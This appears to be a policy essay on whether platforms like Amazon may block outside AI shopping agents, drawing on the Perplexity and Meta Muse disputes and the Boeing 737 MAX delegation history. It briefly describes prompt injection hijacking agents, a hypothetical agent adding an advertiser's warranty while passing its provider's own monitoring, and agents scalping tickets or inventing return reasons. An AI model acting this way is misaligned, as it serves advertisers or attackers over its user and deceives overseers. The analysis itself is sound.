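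Perplexity says Amazon wants to protect its advertising. In its appeal, Perplexity accused Amazon of wanting to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins (2026), *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon's advertising revenue was $68 billion last year, about 10% of its total revenue (TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026)).

Such a shop might block even a perfectly safe agent. Suppose it earns £1 on each sale, plus £3 from ads and extra items when a person browses its pages, but only the £1 when an agent buys. If it blocks agents, some of their users will shop there themselves and the rest will go elsewhere. The shop earns more by blocking if more than a quarter of those users stay, because each one who stays brings in £4 instead of £1. A dominant shop can usually expect that many to stay.

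Amazon also has agents of its own. In May 2026 it put an AI shopping assistant in its search bar by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes Amazon's experimental "Buy for Me" agent, which buys goods from other retailers inside Amazon's app. CNBC reported in January 2026 that some small retailers had found their products listed in the app without their agreement, and that Amazon let them opt out by email. Amazon expects other companies' agents to respect a shop's decision about whether to take part, but its own programme apparently included shops unless they opted out.

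### May a user choose who acts for them?

Perplexity's main principle is that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Pattison and colleagues defend a careful version of this principle. They argue that an agent claims no new right when it buys something its user may already buy, so there should be a strong presumption against blocking an agent that can prove whom it represents.

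This is persuasive for a single purchase within the user's own account, but less so when thousands of agents check prices every few seconds, which no human shopper could do. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) limits the right accordingly. The user must be able to withdraw it. The agent must act under the user's identity, do only what the user's account allows, and respect traffic limits, and it can't defeat security checks.

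Perplexity's refusal to identify its agent, Comet, weakens its case, but identifying it would have meant losing access to Amazon. Comet could have announced itself in a "user-agent string", a short piece of text that browsers send to websites. Amazon, which had already said no, could then have used that text to block it. A rule that makes agents identify themselves will work much better if it also stops sites from refusing an agent merely for being an agent.

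Amazon is now in the same dispute with Meta. It began blocking Meta's Muse agent on 20 September 2026 after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it (Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to capture and store customers' login details, while Meta says the agent can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also objects that Muse can read account pages and purchase history when a user asks it to (Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf*). If those pages were its only concern, Amazon could limit an agent to searching and buying, but it asked Meta to remove the store altogether.

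Meta is in a weak position to complain. In late 2025 it changed WhatsApp's business terms to exclude other companies' general-purpose AI chatbots, which it said strained its systems, but kept its own assistant in the app. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change.

The August ruling may not help Muse. The court relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, whereas Muse runs on computers in Meta's cloud. If other courts follow this reasoning, they will favour agents on users' own computers, which are often harder to supervise. Perplexity could still lose, too. The court left open what it would decide on different facts, and on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that didn't match what its own servers did.

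In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue users too, since the court found that they are the ones who access the site. He worries that people might unknowingly take on serious legal risk, but he also thinks websites need some power to keep out hostile traffic. Amazon is unlikely to sue many customers, though it could threaten to close their accounts.

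Amazon's demand for identification is reasonable, but its blanket refusals go further than its published evidence supports. That could change if Amazon documents losses or stolen accounts involving a particular agent.

### Agents that work for the platform

Opening Amazon to outside agents wouldn't help users much if those agents also served someone else. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar argue that the companies that dominate search, messaging and shopping, or hope to replace those that do, are likely to control the agents people use. An agent that reads your email and does your shopping learns more about you than a search engine. It also becomes harder to leave as it learns your habits, and its owner can steer your purchases. Kapoor and colleagues expect more surveillance, less switching and stronger incumbents.

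They propose "agent advocates", which users would control and which would protect their interests. Building them would require public access to computing power and capable models that the platforms don't own, open standards for safety and for connecting services, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competing agents. Pattison and colleagues, who include Kolt and Lazar, add that such agents could challenge unfair charges or organise complaints from many users with the same problem. A company that made such a charge has little reason to let its own agent do either.

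In the 1970s American Airlines began installing its Sabre booking system in travel agencies. Sabre listed American's flights ahead of its competitors', so travel agents, who in principle worked for their customers, were using a system that favored the airline that built it. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that preferential display was the system's "competitive raison d'être". Federal rules banned this kind of ranking in 1984.

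The companies that supervise AI assistants have some of the same incentives. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and says they don't influence its answers. Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to personalise ads in many countries since December 2025. These companies therefore have, or could have, customers other than the user, though neither example shows that an agent has chosen a worse product for a user.

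The conflict gets worse when the company that supervises the agents also writes their rules. Suppose an assistant provider sells advertising to a warranty company, and its rules let agents add "relevant protection" to a purchase if the total stays within the user's limit. The agent buys a £125 vacuum cleaner with a £20 warranty for someone whose limit is £150. The purchase follows the rules, so the provider's monitoring finds no violation. An outside inspector who checked only whether the company followed its own rules would find none either.

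Another problem arises when the platform also makes the model, as OpenAI does. Much of the rule-breaking in custom GPTs came from OpenAI's own model. Delisting someone else's GPT costs almost nothing, while changing a model that hundreds of millions of people use is expensive and may break other features, so a company will naturally look for faults in the GPT first.

### Security, fraud and someone to sue

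The best argument for agents that platforms control is security. A web page can contain hidden instructions that hijack an agent, and a hijacked agent with access to someone's email and bank account can do a lot of damage. A large provider can notice an attack on a thousand users and protect the rest within hours, which software that people run and update themselves usually can't do. But this is a reason to have a competent company run the agent, and that company doesn't need to sell ads or own the shop the agent buys from.

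Fraud is a harder problem for the shop. To Amazon, a thief with a stolen password looks much like a customer who has sent an agent. Shops partly rely on how people type, scroll and browse to tell them apart, and agents remove or imitate those signals. An agent could carry proof of which company runs it and what the user has authorised, but this would work only if shops could check the proof and providers couldn't easily fake it. Until then, extra checks on unfamiliar agents are reasonable, particularly for gift cards and other goods that thieves can quickly resell.

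The liability argument is the strongest of the three for agents that nobody runs as a business, since there may be no company to refund a bad purchase. An independent provider that charges a subscription could carry insurance or leave a deposit to cover refunds. The law could also require large platforms to act loyally towards their users, as Senator Warner's bill would require of registered agents.

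An agent that is perfectly loyal to its user can also harm other people, so someone still has to protect them. It might buy up concert tickets for its user to resell, or invent a reason to return worn clothes.

A subscription agent with a duty of loyalty and enough money to pay for its mistakes seems better than either extreme. It would address most of the security and liability objections without depending on advertising. But many people will choose a free assistant instead, so the loyalty duty needs to apply to free ones too.

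### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work, because it could never hire enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Under the older system, the FAA chose these employees and they answered directly to it. A programme that Boeing joined in 2009 let the company choose them and had them answer to Boeing managers. Boeing's unit for this work eventually had about 1,500 employees, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

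The FAA initially delegated about a third of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated nearly nine in ten.

The aircraft had new flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. During development, Boeing expanded the software so that it could move part of the tail about four times as far each time it activated, but key FAA staff didn't know about the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and the pilots couldn't recover.

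A team of aviation regulators from several countries reported in October 2019 that the FAA office knew too little about MCAS to judge it properly. The team also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of respondents had perceived such pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The majority staff of a House committee reached harsher conclusions in September 2020. They described a Boeing employee with FAA duties who knew that a cockpit alert didn't work on most MAX aircraft and agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. The FAA didn't hear about the fault until after the first crash. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. So the regulator knew too little, and some of its managers didn't act on what their experts told them.

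Another official review, by a committee the Transportation Secretary appointed, was more favourable to delegation and recommended keeping it. Its report is a reminder that the FAA lacked the staff to do the work itself. Without Boeing's engineers, the agency would have had to hire many more of its own or certify far fewer aircraft.

In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each employee who does delegated work and give them advisers from its own staff. The law penalises managers who interfere with these employees. It also requires manufacturers to disclose software that can control an aircraft without the pilot's input. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating certain critical decisions to it.

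In February 2024, a month after a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, an expert panel found that Boeing's new structure left less room for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. The FAA had taken back the final sign-off of individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume sign-offs every other week.

A regulator of low-risk agents could easily become even more dependent on platforms than the FAA was on Boeing, because it might have no filings, few engineers and no right to see routine logs. Any one shopping agent can do much less harm than an airliner, so copying the whole aviation system would be excessive. But the regulator should have enough specialists to test popular agents itself and should decide in advance which questions it won't delegate. Otherwise, when it is busy, it may delegate a little more to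 platforms each year, as the FAA did to Boeing with the MAX.

### When may a site refuse an agent?

Requiring platforms to admit other companies' agents would most directly address platforms' use of safety rules against rivals. Pattison and colleagues would allow only restrictions that address a concrete harm by the least restrictive means, with openness on both sides. The table shows one way to apply these principles.

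| The site's reason | Evidence it should have | What to try before a full block |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hides what it is | Requests without a valid identity | Ask the provider to identify it, then admit it |
| It sends too many requests | A measurable effect on the service | A limit on requests per minute |
| The user may not have authorised it | No valid proof, or signs of a stolen account | Ask the user to confirm |
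| It has exposed private data | Incidents involving this provider | Close account pages but allow searches |
| It skips ads | No safety evidence would justify a block | A published fee that also applies to the site's own agent |

The last row matters because once a platform must grant access, the conflict can shift to the price. In 2021, a court ordered Apple to let apps link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links, but charged up to 27% on purchases made through them and showed users warning screens. In April 2025, the judge found that Apple had wilfully violated the order. Meta later offered rival chatbots access to WhatsApp in Europe for a fee. Platforms could likewise give an agent access so slow or expensive that nobody uses it.

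Even when the criteria are neutral, there is still the question of who judges the evidence. A US court's 2024 injunction in Epic v. Google offered a useful approach. It let Google apply security checks to rival app stores but required Google to prove that the checks were strictly necessary and narrowly tailored. Technical disputes would go first to a three-person committee, with Google and Epic each choosing one member and those two choosing the third. This process is probably too elaborate to use every time a platform blocks a shopping agent, but a shared panel could handle the larger disputes.

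Developers also need reasons for a platform's decisions and a way to appeal them. The EU's 2019 regulation on platforms and their business users provided for both, and required 30 days' notice before most complete terminations. These rights work well against mistakes, since a developer can fix a fault once it is explained, but less well against deliberate exclusion if the company that benefits makes the final decision. A small developer may also run out of money before winning an appeal, so appeals about access should be decided within days or weeks.

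Separating review from sales would help most when a company supervises its own agent. Reviewers shouldn't need the advertising team's approval to stop a feature, or have to work within a revenue limit like the one Meta set for its scam-ad team. But formally separate reviewers can still have a conflict of interest if the product team controls their pay and job security. Boeing's experience suggests that someone outside that team should control both, and that a regulator should be able to talk to reviewers without their managers present.

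Outside certifiers could decide which agents deserve protected access. In Zhang and Xu's model, the platform must admit an agent that meets the standard but can refuse one that fails. Platforms then can't demand a share of a certified agent's value by threatening to exclude it, but agent makers still have a reason to invest in safety. In the simulations, this arrangement does better than complete control by either side, at least under the assumptions Zhang and Xu chose. The simulations don't use data from real disputes.

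Certification also moves the conflict of interest to the certifier, which may depend on agent makers for its fees, much as paid auditors depend on platforms. Large companies could write a standard that only they can afford to meet. A certificate that costs £50,000 a year, for example, would cost 5p per purchase for an agent that makes a million purchases a year, but £50 for one that makes a thousand. Fees that rise with size would partly solve this, and small agents could start with low spending limits and fewer tests. Certifiers would still need to repeat some tests without warning, since a provider can change its model the day after passing.
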